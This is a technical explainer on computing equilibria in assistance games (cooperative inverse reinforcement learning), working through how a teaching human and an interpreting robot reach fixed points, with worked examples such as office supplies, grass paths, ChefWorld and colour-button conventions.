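# Computing equilibria between humans who teach and robots that interpret them

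## Background: a shared goal that only the human knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together on a task. Both do well exactly when the task goes well by the person's standard, which only the person knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study how a machine should help someone whose wishes it has to work out from her behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" decision problems and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gave the game its other common name, CIRL. Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the machine's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player with choices of her own, which matters here because a player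 can choose to teach the machine.

The model is motivated by the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. One remedy is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal for it. Adopting the inferred reward function as the robot's own causes two problems. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn to seek coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. The second, more fundamental problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it rather little. A person who wanted the robot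 to learn would act differently, for instance by showing it where the spare beans are.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions.
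- Θ, the set of possible goals. One of them, θ, is the real one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and the goal.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Both players know all of these rules, including the prior. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Only the human sees θ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so the human's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can depend only on what has happened. The rewards are not part of the history the robot may use, since it could otherwise read the goal off them. A pair of policies earns the expected value of

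Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ),

and the optimal joint policy is the pair for which this is highest. The players never have a conflict of interest. All the difficulty comes from what the robot does not know.

The goal θ can be almost anything that determines the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests a program should pass. In their Minecraft game, θ is the house the human wants to build, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

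The order of moves varies between papers. In the 2016 definition, the players act at the same time. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she commits to hers, because people can usually guess a robot's movement from its beginning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human go first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version. In each round, the human sees the goal and acts, the robot sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. A human policy is then a map from goals to actions, and a robot policy is a map from her actions to responses. Her action both earns reward directly and serves as a signal to the robot.

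### Best responses and the reason to teach

A best response is the policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the consequences of best responses with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

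Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though no robot were there, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way will infer from the two staples that she prefers staples, but not by how much, and its best response is to make 90 more. Those are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she had made one of each, the same robot would have inferred that she values the two equally and made 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She would have given up 0.02 at the start and gained 4.1 later.

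So her best response to this robot differs from the behaviour it expects of her. She gets no reward for teaching itself, but she teaches because a better-informed robot gets her more reward. Fisac and colleagues point out that this makes the game different from a classroom, where the learner's understanding is itself the aim. In an assistance game, a human has no reason to explain anything that would not change what the robot does for her.

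### Beliefs and noisy choices

The robot's knowledge of the goal takes the form of a belief, a probability b(θ) for each possible goal. After the human takes an action a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = P(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all possible goals θ′. In words, each goal's old probability is multiplied by the chance that a human with that goal would have done a, and the results are scaled so that they add up to 1.

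The robot's update depends on P(a | θ), which it cannot observe and has to get from a model of the human. Two robots with the same prior can watch the same action and reach quite different beliefs if their models differ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the update depends on the human's entire policy, because what an action reveals about one goal depends on what she would have done with a different goal.

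The usual model of the human is Boltzmann-rational. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value given her goal and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, she picks each half the time when β = 0, the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1, and the better one more than 99% of the time when β = 5. As β goes to infinity, she picks only the best action, or picks evenly among the best if several tie. Some authors instead divide Q by a "temperature", which is equal to 1/β.

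The model includes noise partly because people make mistakes. Fisac and colleagues also use it to account for the fact that a human who teaches needs to know what the robot currently believes, but can only estimate it. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human teaching a robot by steering it across a grid, she did best when the robot assumed an intermediate amount of noise. When β is near 0 (high noise), the robot treats every path as equally likely whatever the goal, so it learns nothing. When β is very high (low noise), many different goals predict the same path, so she can't show the robot which one she has.

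### Planning when part of the state is hidden

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent making a series of decisions. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the same except that the agent cannot see the state and must instead act on observations whose probabilities depend on the state.

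*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains the classic result that an agent can choose its best action using only its belief about the current state, rather than everything it has seen and done. After each step, the agent updates this belief by working out where its last action is likely to have taken the world, then applying Bayes' rule to the new observation. An agent may therefore do well to use a step to gather information. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because a full plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

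When the human's policy is fixed, an assistance game is a POMDP for the robot. The goal is the hidden part of the state, and the human's actions are the observations. Laidlaw and colleagues build their assistant on this equivalence, which they credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). The equivalence no longer holds in this simple form when the human adapts to the robot. In an ordinary POMDP, the chance of an observation depends on the state of the world, but Hadfield-Menell notes that a person's reason to communicate depends on what the robot already knows. For example, a person has no reason to repeat a coffee order that the robot has already understood.

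### Two kinds of human and two kinds of robot

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always fine, but does not know whether walking on the grass is allowed. It watches a human who does know take either a path over the grass or one along the pavement.

A literal human acts as if no robot were learning from her. If grass is allowed, both paths suit her equally well, so she takes each with equal probability. A pedagogic human chooses partly for what the robot will infer. If grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because the robot can then be certain that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both humans keep to the pavement.

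A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, as standard IRL does, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. Fisac and colleagues took the term "pragmatic" from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why a speaker chose her words over others she could have used.

Suppose each robot starts with an even belief, 1/2 that grass is allowed and 1/2 that it is not, and then sees the human take the pavement. For the literal robot, the chance of this is 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives

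(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

as its new belief that grass is allowed. For the pragmatic robot, the chance of seeing the pavement taken is 0 if grass is allowed, so its new belief is

(0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.

If the human had walked on the grass, both robots would have become certain that it was allowed. They disagree only about what to infer from her staying off it.

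The literal robot is left in doubt because the two paths are tied. It already imagines a human who never makes a mistake, so assuming a more rational one would not remove the doubt. More walks would help if she chose afresh each time. A second walk along the pavement would lower the robot's belief that grass is allowed from 1/3 to 1/5, and a third would lower it to 1/9. The pragmatic robot becomes certain after one walk that grass is not allowed, and would do so from any starting belief except certainty that it is.

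The pragmatic robot's fast inference is reliable only if the human is pedagogic, as it assumes. If grass is allowed and the human is in fact literal, she will take the pavement half the time, and the robot will then be certain that grass is forbidden. It cannot recover even if she later crosses the grass, because it has ruled out the only goal under which she would do so, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Adding a little noise to the model fixes this. If the robot allows that a pedagogic human might take the pavement one time in twenty when grass is allowed, its belief that grass is allowed falls to 1/21 instead of 0, and one walk on the grass corrects it. The opposite mistake is milder in this example, since a literal robot that sees a pedagogic human keep to the pavement is only left with unnecessary doubt about whether grass is allowed.

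Researchers number these levels of reasoning inconsistently. Milli and Dragan write H0 and R0 for the literal human and robot, and H1 and R1 for the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot, which they call the "pedagogic robot". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac label the same four players H0, R1, H2 and R3, so their R1 is the literal robot, while Milli and Dragan's is the pragmatic one. Work on language usually starts from the listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses L0 for a literal listener, S1 for a speaker who reasons about that listener, and L1 for a listener who reasons about that speaker. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) numbers the levels L0, S1, L2 and S3. To avoid confusion, the sections below use names instead of numbers.

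This reasoning also has to stop somewhere. The human reasons about the robot's belief, the robot reasons about her reasoning, and she reasons about that, which Fisac and colleagues describe as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In the grass example, the reasoning ends by itself. When the robot is pragmatic, the pedagogic human still does best to walk on the grass when she may and on the pavement when she may not. The robot still interprets her correctly, so neither has any reason to change. How can anyone compute such a pair of policies in larger games, where her actions carry penalties and the robot's belief shifts with every step? And how much worse will the robot do if it has to settle on a model of the human before it knows which kind she is, and assumes the wrong one?

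## The joint fixed point of teaching and interpretation

At a joint fixed point, the human's choices are best given how the robot interprets them, and the robot's interpretation is correct given how she chooses. The grass example reaches one almost at once because it has only two goals and two paths. The paperclips-and-staples game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a continuous range of goals but is still small enough to solve by hand.

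### Solving the office-supplies game

In that game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then adds 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

The robot acts last and learns nothing more before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot in this situation does best by treating the average θ in its belief as the true one. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. So the robot should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

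A literal human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A literal robot that sees two staples therefore spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 1/2. Its average is 1/4, and it makes 90 staples. Two paperclips lead it to make 90 paperclips in the same way. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each. (A literal human who never errs would make one of each only at exactly θ = 1/2, which has probability zero. A robot that allowed for errors would still give the same reply, because the errors are symmetric around 1/2 and m stays there.)

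The human can now work out what each of her options leads to:

| She makes | The robot adds | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making two staples is better than making one of each only if 92(1 − θ) > 51, or θ < 41/92. Making two paperclips is better than making one of each only if θ > 51/92. Between those values, about 0.446 and 0.554, her best response is to make one of each. This interval includes θ = 0.49, which is why she earned 51 there instead of 46.92.

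Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers of IRL-based robots should expect experienced users to violate the assumption behind the robot's inference.

This is not yet a fixed point, because the human has changed her policy and the robot's old reading of her actions is out of date. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22. One of each now covers the whole interval from 41/92 to 51/92, and its average is still 1/2. Two paperclips now give an average of about 0.78. All three beliefs have changed, but none of the averages has crossed 4/9 or 5/9, so the robot's best replies are the same as before, and so is the human's best response to them. The revised pair is therefore a fixed point, reached after the human changed her policy once.

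Averaged over all goals, the literal pair earns 69.00 and the revised pair 69.27. The gain is small because teaching changes the outcome for only about 11% of goals, although the gain is almost 5 for goals near 1/2. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28. Teaching therefore recovers about 98% of what the pair loses because the robot doesn't know θ, even though the human has only three possible signals for infinitely many goals.

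### The same circle without rewards

Work on teaching had already described this kind of mutual dependence for a teacher and a learner whose only task is communication. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) defines it with two equations. The learner's belief in a hypothesis, given some data, is proportional to the probability that the teacher would choose those data for that hypothesis, multiplied by the learner's prior. The teacher's probability of choosing the data is proportional to the belief in the hypothesis that they would produce in the learner, multiplied by her own prior tendency to choose them. Because each equation depends on the other, one can solve them by starting from a literal teacher and applying them in turn until nothing changes. When both priors are uniform, this amounts to writing the probabilities in a table and repeatedly rescaling first its rows and then its columns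 to add up to 1.

In the grass example, a literal robot that sees the human on the pavement believes with probability 1/3 that grass is allowed, and if it sees her on the grass it is certain. Suppose she chooses each path with probability proportional to how strongly it would make the robot believe the truth. When grass is allowed, the grass has weight 1 and the pavement has weight 1/3, so she takes the pavement a quarter of the time. If the robot expects this, its belief after seeing her on the pavement falls to 1/5. Further rounds of this reasoning lower it to 1/7, then 1/9, and on towards 0. She has still walked only once, and the belief falls because each player takes more of the other's reasoning into account. The limit is the pair of policies that the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot reached earlier.

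*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) gives an example with the same structure. One piece of data fits both hypotheses, A and B, and another fits only A. A teacher who wants to convey A uses the piece that fits only A, so the ambiguous piece can stand for B.

### Four equations for a game with rewards

In an assistance game, the robot's belief affects the human only through the robot's actions, so Fisac and colleagues include the value of the game in the circular definition of teaching and interpretation. They write Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for the best total reward the team can expect if the state is s, the robot's belief is b, the goal is θ and the players now take actions aᴴ and aᴿ, with the robot moving first.

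The human's choice is Boltzmann-rational in this value (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

This looks like the usual model of a noisy human, but it describes a teacher because Q accounts for everything the robot will do later, which depends on what the robot comes to believe. An action that misleads the robot has a low Q even if it gets some of the work done.

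The robot's belief update is Bayes' rule, with the human's choice rule as the likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ)

This makes the robot pragmatic. The state, the old belief and the two actions fully determine the new belief, so the human can predict it.

The robot has no noise in its own choice. It picks the action with the highest expected value, averaging over the goals it thinks possible and over what the human would do under each:

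πᴿ(s, b) = the aᴿ that maximises Σ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where the sum runs over all goals θ and all human actions aᴴ. Fisac and colleagues assume that there is a single best action or a rule for breaking ties. They also point out that the robot is not simply acting on its best guess of the goal. Its own action affects what she does next, and so what it will learn, and Q takes account of this too.

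The last equation is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[Q′(s′, b′, aᴴ′, aᴿ′; θ)]

Here E is the expected value and Q′ is the value function at the next step. The next state s′ comes from the transition rule, the next belief b′ from the belief update, and the next actions from the two players' choice rules.

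### Where the circle closes

In an ordinary POMDP, a planner can write down the belief update before computing any values. Here it can't, because the update and the values depend on each other. The action value Q depends on the robot's new belief b′, because the value of a human action depends on what the robot will do after seeing it. The new belief depends on the human's policy πᴴ, because the robot needs the probability that the human would take that action, and πᴴ in turn depends on Q.

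This circularity also means that the human cannot work out her policy for her actual goal without working out her policies for the other goals she might have had. If grass is forbidden, the value of staying on the pavement depends on what the robot will conclude from it. That conclusion depends on how often she would stay on the pavement if grass were allowed, which in turn depends on what staying there would be worth in that case.

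Fisac and colleagues deal with this by backward induction, which means solving the last step first. On the last step there is no future, so Q is just the immediate reward, and there is neither circularity nor a reason to teach. One step earlier, the value of every possible next state and belief is already known. The only unknowns are the values of the human's actions at this step, one for each action and goal. These values determine her choices, and her choices determine the robot's new beliefs, which in turn determine the values. The planner looks for a set of values that this loop leaves unchanged. It does this for every state, belief and robot action, and then moves back another step. Each fixed point therefore depends on those already found for later steps.

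The grass example shows a single link of this chain once the paths have rewards. The human walks first, then the robot, and the game ends. If grass is allowed, the team receives a reward of 1 when the robot cuts across it. If grass is forbidden, the reward is −1 when the human crosses it and −3 when the robot does. All other walks have a reward of 0. The robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and β is 3.

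On the last step, a robot that believes with probability b that grass is allowed expects b − 3(1 − b) from cutting across. It will cut across when this is positive, which is when b is more than 3/4.

We start by guessing that the robot will cut across the grass if it sees the human on it and will otherwise stay off. If grass is allowed, the grass is then worth 1 to her and the pavement 0, so she takes the grass about 95% of the time. If grass is forbidden, she loses 1 by crossing it and another 3 when the robot follows, so she almost never crosses. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that grass is allowed is then close to 1 after it sees her on the grass and about 0.045 after it sees her on the pavement. The robot cuts across only when this belief is above 3/4, so it acts as we guessed, and the guess is a fixed point.

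A different guess is that the robot will stay on the pavement whatever she does. If grass is allowed, she then has no reason to prefer either path and takes the grass half the time. If grass is forbidden, she strays onto it about 5% of the time. But a robot that saw her on the grass would then assign probability 0.91 to grass being allowed, and would cut across. This contradicts the guess, so the guess is not a fixed point.

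In this version, the human's slip rate follows from β and from how much reward she would lose through a misunderstanding, so nobody has to choose it separately, as the earlier pragmatic robot required. If the shortcut were worth 2 instead of 1, she would stay off permitted grass only about once in 400 walks, and the robot could draw a stronger conclusion from seeing her stay off the grass.

In larger games, the belief can take a continuous range of values, and Fisac and colleagues solved their first example on a grid of beliefs. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) write in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method does not guarantee an optimal answer. They avoid the circularity by fixing the robot's future plan before computing the human's values.

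### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the equations in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen in which a human and a robot prepare a meal that only the human has chosen. The pair earns a reward only if it completes the human's recipe. Both can chop spinach, chop tomatoes and slice bread, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread.

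The simplest scenario has only these two recipes. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn.

A literal robot learns too little from the human's actions. It assumes that she acts as though it already knew the recipe, in which case she could wait and leave the rest of the work to it whichever meal she wanted. It continues to believe she wants salad, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot considers what she would have done if she had wanted salad and had known that it was unsure. She would have added spinach, which a salad needs and which would ruin a soup. She did not, so the robot infers that she wants soup. The human acts the same way with both robots, and the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

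The meaning of waiting depends on the game. Malik and colleagues solved another cooking game, in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. At the fixed point, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting signals the sandwich because tomatoes clearly signal soup and either shared ingredient would be ambiguous. By waiting, the human gives up a turn she could have spent on the sandwich, purely to be understood, just as she gave up useful work when she made one staple and one paperclip.

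Fisac and colleagues then computed solutions for a version of ChefWorld with four recipes, in which the robot initially considers each recipe equally likely. The table gives the probability that the team completes the right recipe.

| Human | Joint solution | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| β = 5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Fully rational | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Both approaches do badly at β = 1, partly because success is worth only 1 more than failure, so a human this noisy often errs even when one action guarantees the meal and another ruins it. The gap between the approaches is widest at β = 5, where the joint solution succeeds about twice as often as IRL. With a rather noisy human (β = 2.5), the joint solution does about as well as IRL does with a perfect human.

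The joint solution naturally gains more than IRL as the noise first falls. A more reliable human gives clearer signals, so the robot can draw stronger conclusions, which makes signalling more worthwhile for her.

The two columns differ in both players: the joint solution pairs a human who teaches with a robot that expects her to, while the IRL column pairs a human who ignores the robot's inferences with a robot that expects that. The table therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. The humans are also simulated, and each behaves exactly as the robot's model of her predicts. As a proof of concept, ChefWorld shows that the equations have useful solutions in a small game and that these solutions can be much better than IRL when both players follow them.

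### Optimal pairs, mutual best responses and noisy fixed points

Papers on assistance games use "solution" and "equilibrium" for three things that can differ: the optimal joint policy, a pair of mutual best responses, and a fixed point with a noisy human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal joint policy as the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. In principle, one can compute this policy by turning the game into a POMDP. They warn that computing it is not the same as solving the game in practice, since a designer can program the robot but not the person who uses it.

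A pair of mutual best responses is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing alone, the new pair would earn more for both, since they share a reward, and so the old pair could not have been optimal. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives this short proof in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same argument.

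The converse is false, since an equilibrium can fall short of the best joint outcome by any amount. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn nothing if both choose 0, earn K if both choose 1, and lose P if their choices differ. When both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, however large K is.

The office-supplies game can get stuck in the same way. Suppose both players know that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely. When a literal robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is now 0.45, just above 4/9, so it makes 50 of each item. It does the same whatever the human makes, so her best response is to make two of whichever item she prefers, which is literal behaviour. The two literal strategies are now best responses to each other, and they earn 51.10 on average.

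But the earlier teaching pair is also still a fixed point, and it earns 51.96. There, she makes two staples only if θ is below 41/92, so the robot can safely reply with 90 more. The literal human makes two staples too often for the robot to take them as a strong signal, and the robot's caution removes her reason to be more selective. If these players started out literal and took turns finding best responses, they would never reach the better pair. This method worked quickly in the original game, but whether it works depends on the prior.

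The fixed point of Fisac and colleagues is different because its human is noisy. The robot plays a best response to her, but she only approximately plays a best response to the robot. In the grass game with stakes, she stays off permitted grass about 5% of the time, even though the team then misses the shortcut. The pair earns 0.48 on average, while the optimal joint policy earns 0.50. As β rises, she makes this mistake less often, and in the limit she also plays a best response. In the ChefWorld table, the joint solution with a fully rational human succeeds 100% of the time, so it must be an optimal joint policy. The values for β = 1, 2.5 and 5 come from noisy fixed points.

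Even without noise, the players can settle on a pair that is not optimal. In the grass game, a reversed code also satisfies the four equations: the robot cuts across after seeing the human on the pavement and stays off after seeing her on the grass. If grass is forbidden, her best choice is to walk on it herself, for a penalty of 1, to stop the robot from doing so for a penalty of 3. With this pair, the players earn 0 on average instead of 0.50, even if the human is perfectly rational, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

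## Several fixed points and the choice of a convention

The reversed code in the grass game earns less than the natural one, so a planner that compares values can discard it. Fisac and colleagues give an example where comparing values does not help. The human presses a red or a blue button, and the robot then picks up a red or a blue object. Suppose she wants the red object with probability 0.6 and the blue one with probability 0.4, and the object she wants is worth 1 and the other 0.

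Most people would press the button that matches the colour of the object they want. If the robot expects this, pressing the matching button is the human's best response, and the robot interprets her correctly. But if the robot takes the red button as a request for the blue object and the blue button as a request for the red one, her best response is to press the opposite colour, and the robot again interprets her correctly. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same two solutions for any game in which a sender uses two messages to report one of two states. Either assignment works because the messages have no meaning in advance.

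The table gives the average reward for each combination of policies.

| | Robot expects matching colours | Robot expects crossed colours | Robot always picks red |
|---|---|---|---|
| She presses the matching colour | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| She presses the opposite colour | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| She always presses red | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A robot can solve the equations correctly, find the matched code, and still bring the wrong object every time because the human is using the crossed code. The robot cannot tell from the solution which code she is using. The number of perfect codes also grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 with ten buttons and ten objects. If the human and the robot each picked one of these at random, the robot would bring the right object one time in ten on average, which is no better than guessing.

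### When the buttons mean nothing

The bottom right cell of the table is also an equilibrium. If the human always presses red, the robot learns nothing from the button, so its best choice is the object she is more likely to want. If the robot always picks up the red object, she has no reason to press one button rather than the other. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they earn 0.6 when they could earn 1.

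Noise does not remove this equilibrium. If the robot ignores the buttons, a Boltzmann-rational human presses each one half the time, whatever she wants, so the robot is still right to ignore her. The similar guess in the grass game failed because crossing forbidden grass carried a penalty for the human, which pressing a button does not. Her being on the grass was therefore informative even when the robot paid no attention.

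A small effort to communicate does not remove it either. Suppose she starts to press the matching colour 55% of the time. After a blue press, the robot's belief that she wants the red object is

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55,

so it still picks up the red one. She would have to press the matching colour more than 60% of the time before a blue press changed what the robot does.

Economists have proposed several criteria for choosing among the equilibria of signalling games. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes ranking equilibria by how persuasive they are, but includes examples in which neither the existing criteria nor this ranking selects a single equilibrium. In one example, two equilibria are both more persuasive than the uninformative one, but the ranking between those two is circular. In the button game, comparing values rules out the uninformative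 equilibrium but can't separate the matched code from the crossed one, because swapping the names of the buttons turns one into the other.

### Agreeing in advance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by assumption. The POMDP they use to find an optimal joint policy has a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their policies. The coordinator could choose a code arbitrarily, because both players would receive the same one. In a footnote, they acknowledge that a coordination problem arises when several pairs of policies are optimal, and leave it to future work. Fisac and colleagues call prior coordination a nontrivial assumption when one of the players is a person.

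The robot benefits from the buttons only if it is more than 60% sure which code the human is using. Let p be the probability it gives to the matched code, and 1 − p the probability it gives to the crossed code. After a blue press, either she uses the matched code and wants blue, which has probability 0.4p, or she uses the crossed code and wants red, which has probability 0.6(1 − p). Picking up the blue object is better only if p is above 0.6. Similarly, the robot should follow the crossed code only if p is below 0.4. In between, for example when it is 55% sure of the matched code, it does best to ignore the buttons and pick up the red object.

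### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to account for this. Matching colours stand out, so a person who has never seen the machine will probably use the matched code.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they agree. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The paper formalizes this by giving each equilibrium a salience score and defining the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. This definition picks out one equilibrium for both players only under strong assumptions. If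 the matched code stands out most to the human and the crossed code to the robot, they will fail to coordinate when each chooses its own focal point.

Whether a machine finds the same things salient as people do is therefore an empirical question. Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose central options, while people also used other cues. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Telling the models to choose what was most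 culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people, because each group can consistently favour a different answer. Another experiment by Aharon and colleagues is closer to the robot's problem. Two players independently assign each of several disks on a board to one of themselves. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Every way of dividing the disks without a dispute is an equilibrium, and a natural rule is to give each disk to the nearer player. The experiment paired models with the recorded choices of students. With a plain prompt, the human side earned 32.0 on average with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B, although the two models' own earnings were almost equal.

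### Starting from a literal human

Another way to choose a convention is to start with a literal human and have each player respond to the other in turn. In the grass example, even a literal robot that sees her walk on the grass infers that doing so is allowed. Each later round of reasoning builds on this inference, so the players never reach the reversed code.

This works because literal behaviour already differs between the goals. With the buttons, literal behaviour is the same for both goals because neither button does anything for a human who disregards the robot. She presses each half the time, the robot ignores her, and the reasoning ends at the uninformative equilibrium. If she has a habit of pressing the matching colour, the outcome depends on how the robot chooses its actions. A robot that always takes the best action responds to her press only if the habit is stronger than 60%.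 A robot that chooses with some noise, like the literal robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, picks the blue object slightly more often after a blue press even if the habit is weak, which gives a human who wants blue a reason to press blue every time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also show how a designer can rule out arbitrary codes. In their block-building task, the human does not care where the structure stands or which way it faces, so their model treats all placements of the first block as the same action. They do this to stop a Boltzmann model from counting equivalent actions separately, but it also prevents the human from using the first block's position as a code for one shape or the other. Such a code could carry information only if the human and the robot had agreed on it beforehand.

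### Teaching as the only aim

For pure teaching, the theory predicts exactly which fixed point a given start leads to. The payoff here is the learner's accuracy, measured as the average probability it gives to the right hypothesis. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, a teacher who uses one message per hypothesis scores 1 with a learner who uses the same code, 0 with one who uses the crossed code, and 1/2 with one who learns nothing.

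The repeated rescaling of rows and columns from the previous section is called Sinkhorn iteration. The rows give the learner's beliefs, the columns give the teacher's choices, and the starting entries are weights for how well each message fits each hypothesis. Suppose both goals are now equally likely. The red button has a weight of 4 for the red object and 1 for the blue one, while the blue button has a weight of 1 for each, so taken literally, it favors neither object.

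| Step | Red button, wants red | Red button, wants blue | Blue button, wants red | Blue button, wants blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescale rows | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescale columns | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Rescale rows | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Rescale columns | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The blue button comes to suggest the blue object, because someone who wanted the red one would more probably have pressed red.

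The limit follows from the product of the two entries for matching colours divided by the product of the other two. This ratio starts at (4 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 4 and stays there, because rescaling a row or column changes both products by the same factor. In the limit, every row and column adds up to 1, so the matching entries both equal some number q and the others both equal 1 − q. Then q² / (1 − q)² = 4, which gives q = 2/3. If the starting ratio is above 1, the players end up leaning towards the matched code. If it is below 1, they lean towards the crossed code, and if it is exactly 1, the buttons mean nothing. Every value of q is a fixed point, so there are infinitely many, and the starting table determines which one the players reach.

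A robot rewarded for fetching the right object would always pick up the red object after the human pressed red, rather than doing so with probability 2/3. The human would then always press the matching colour.

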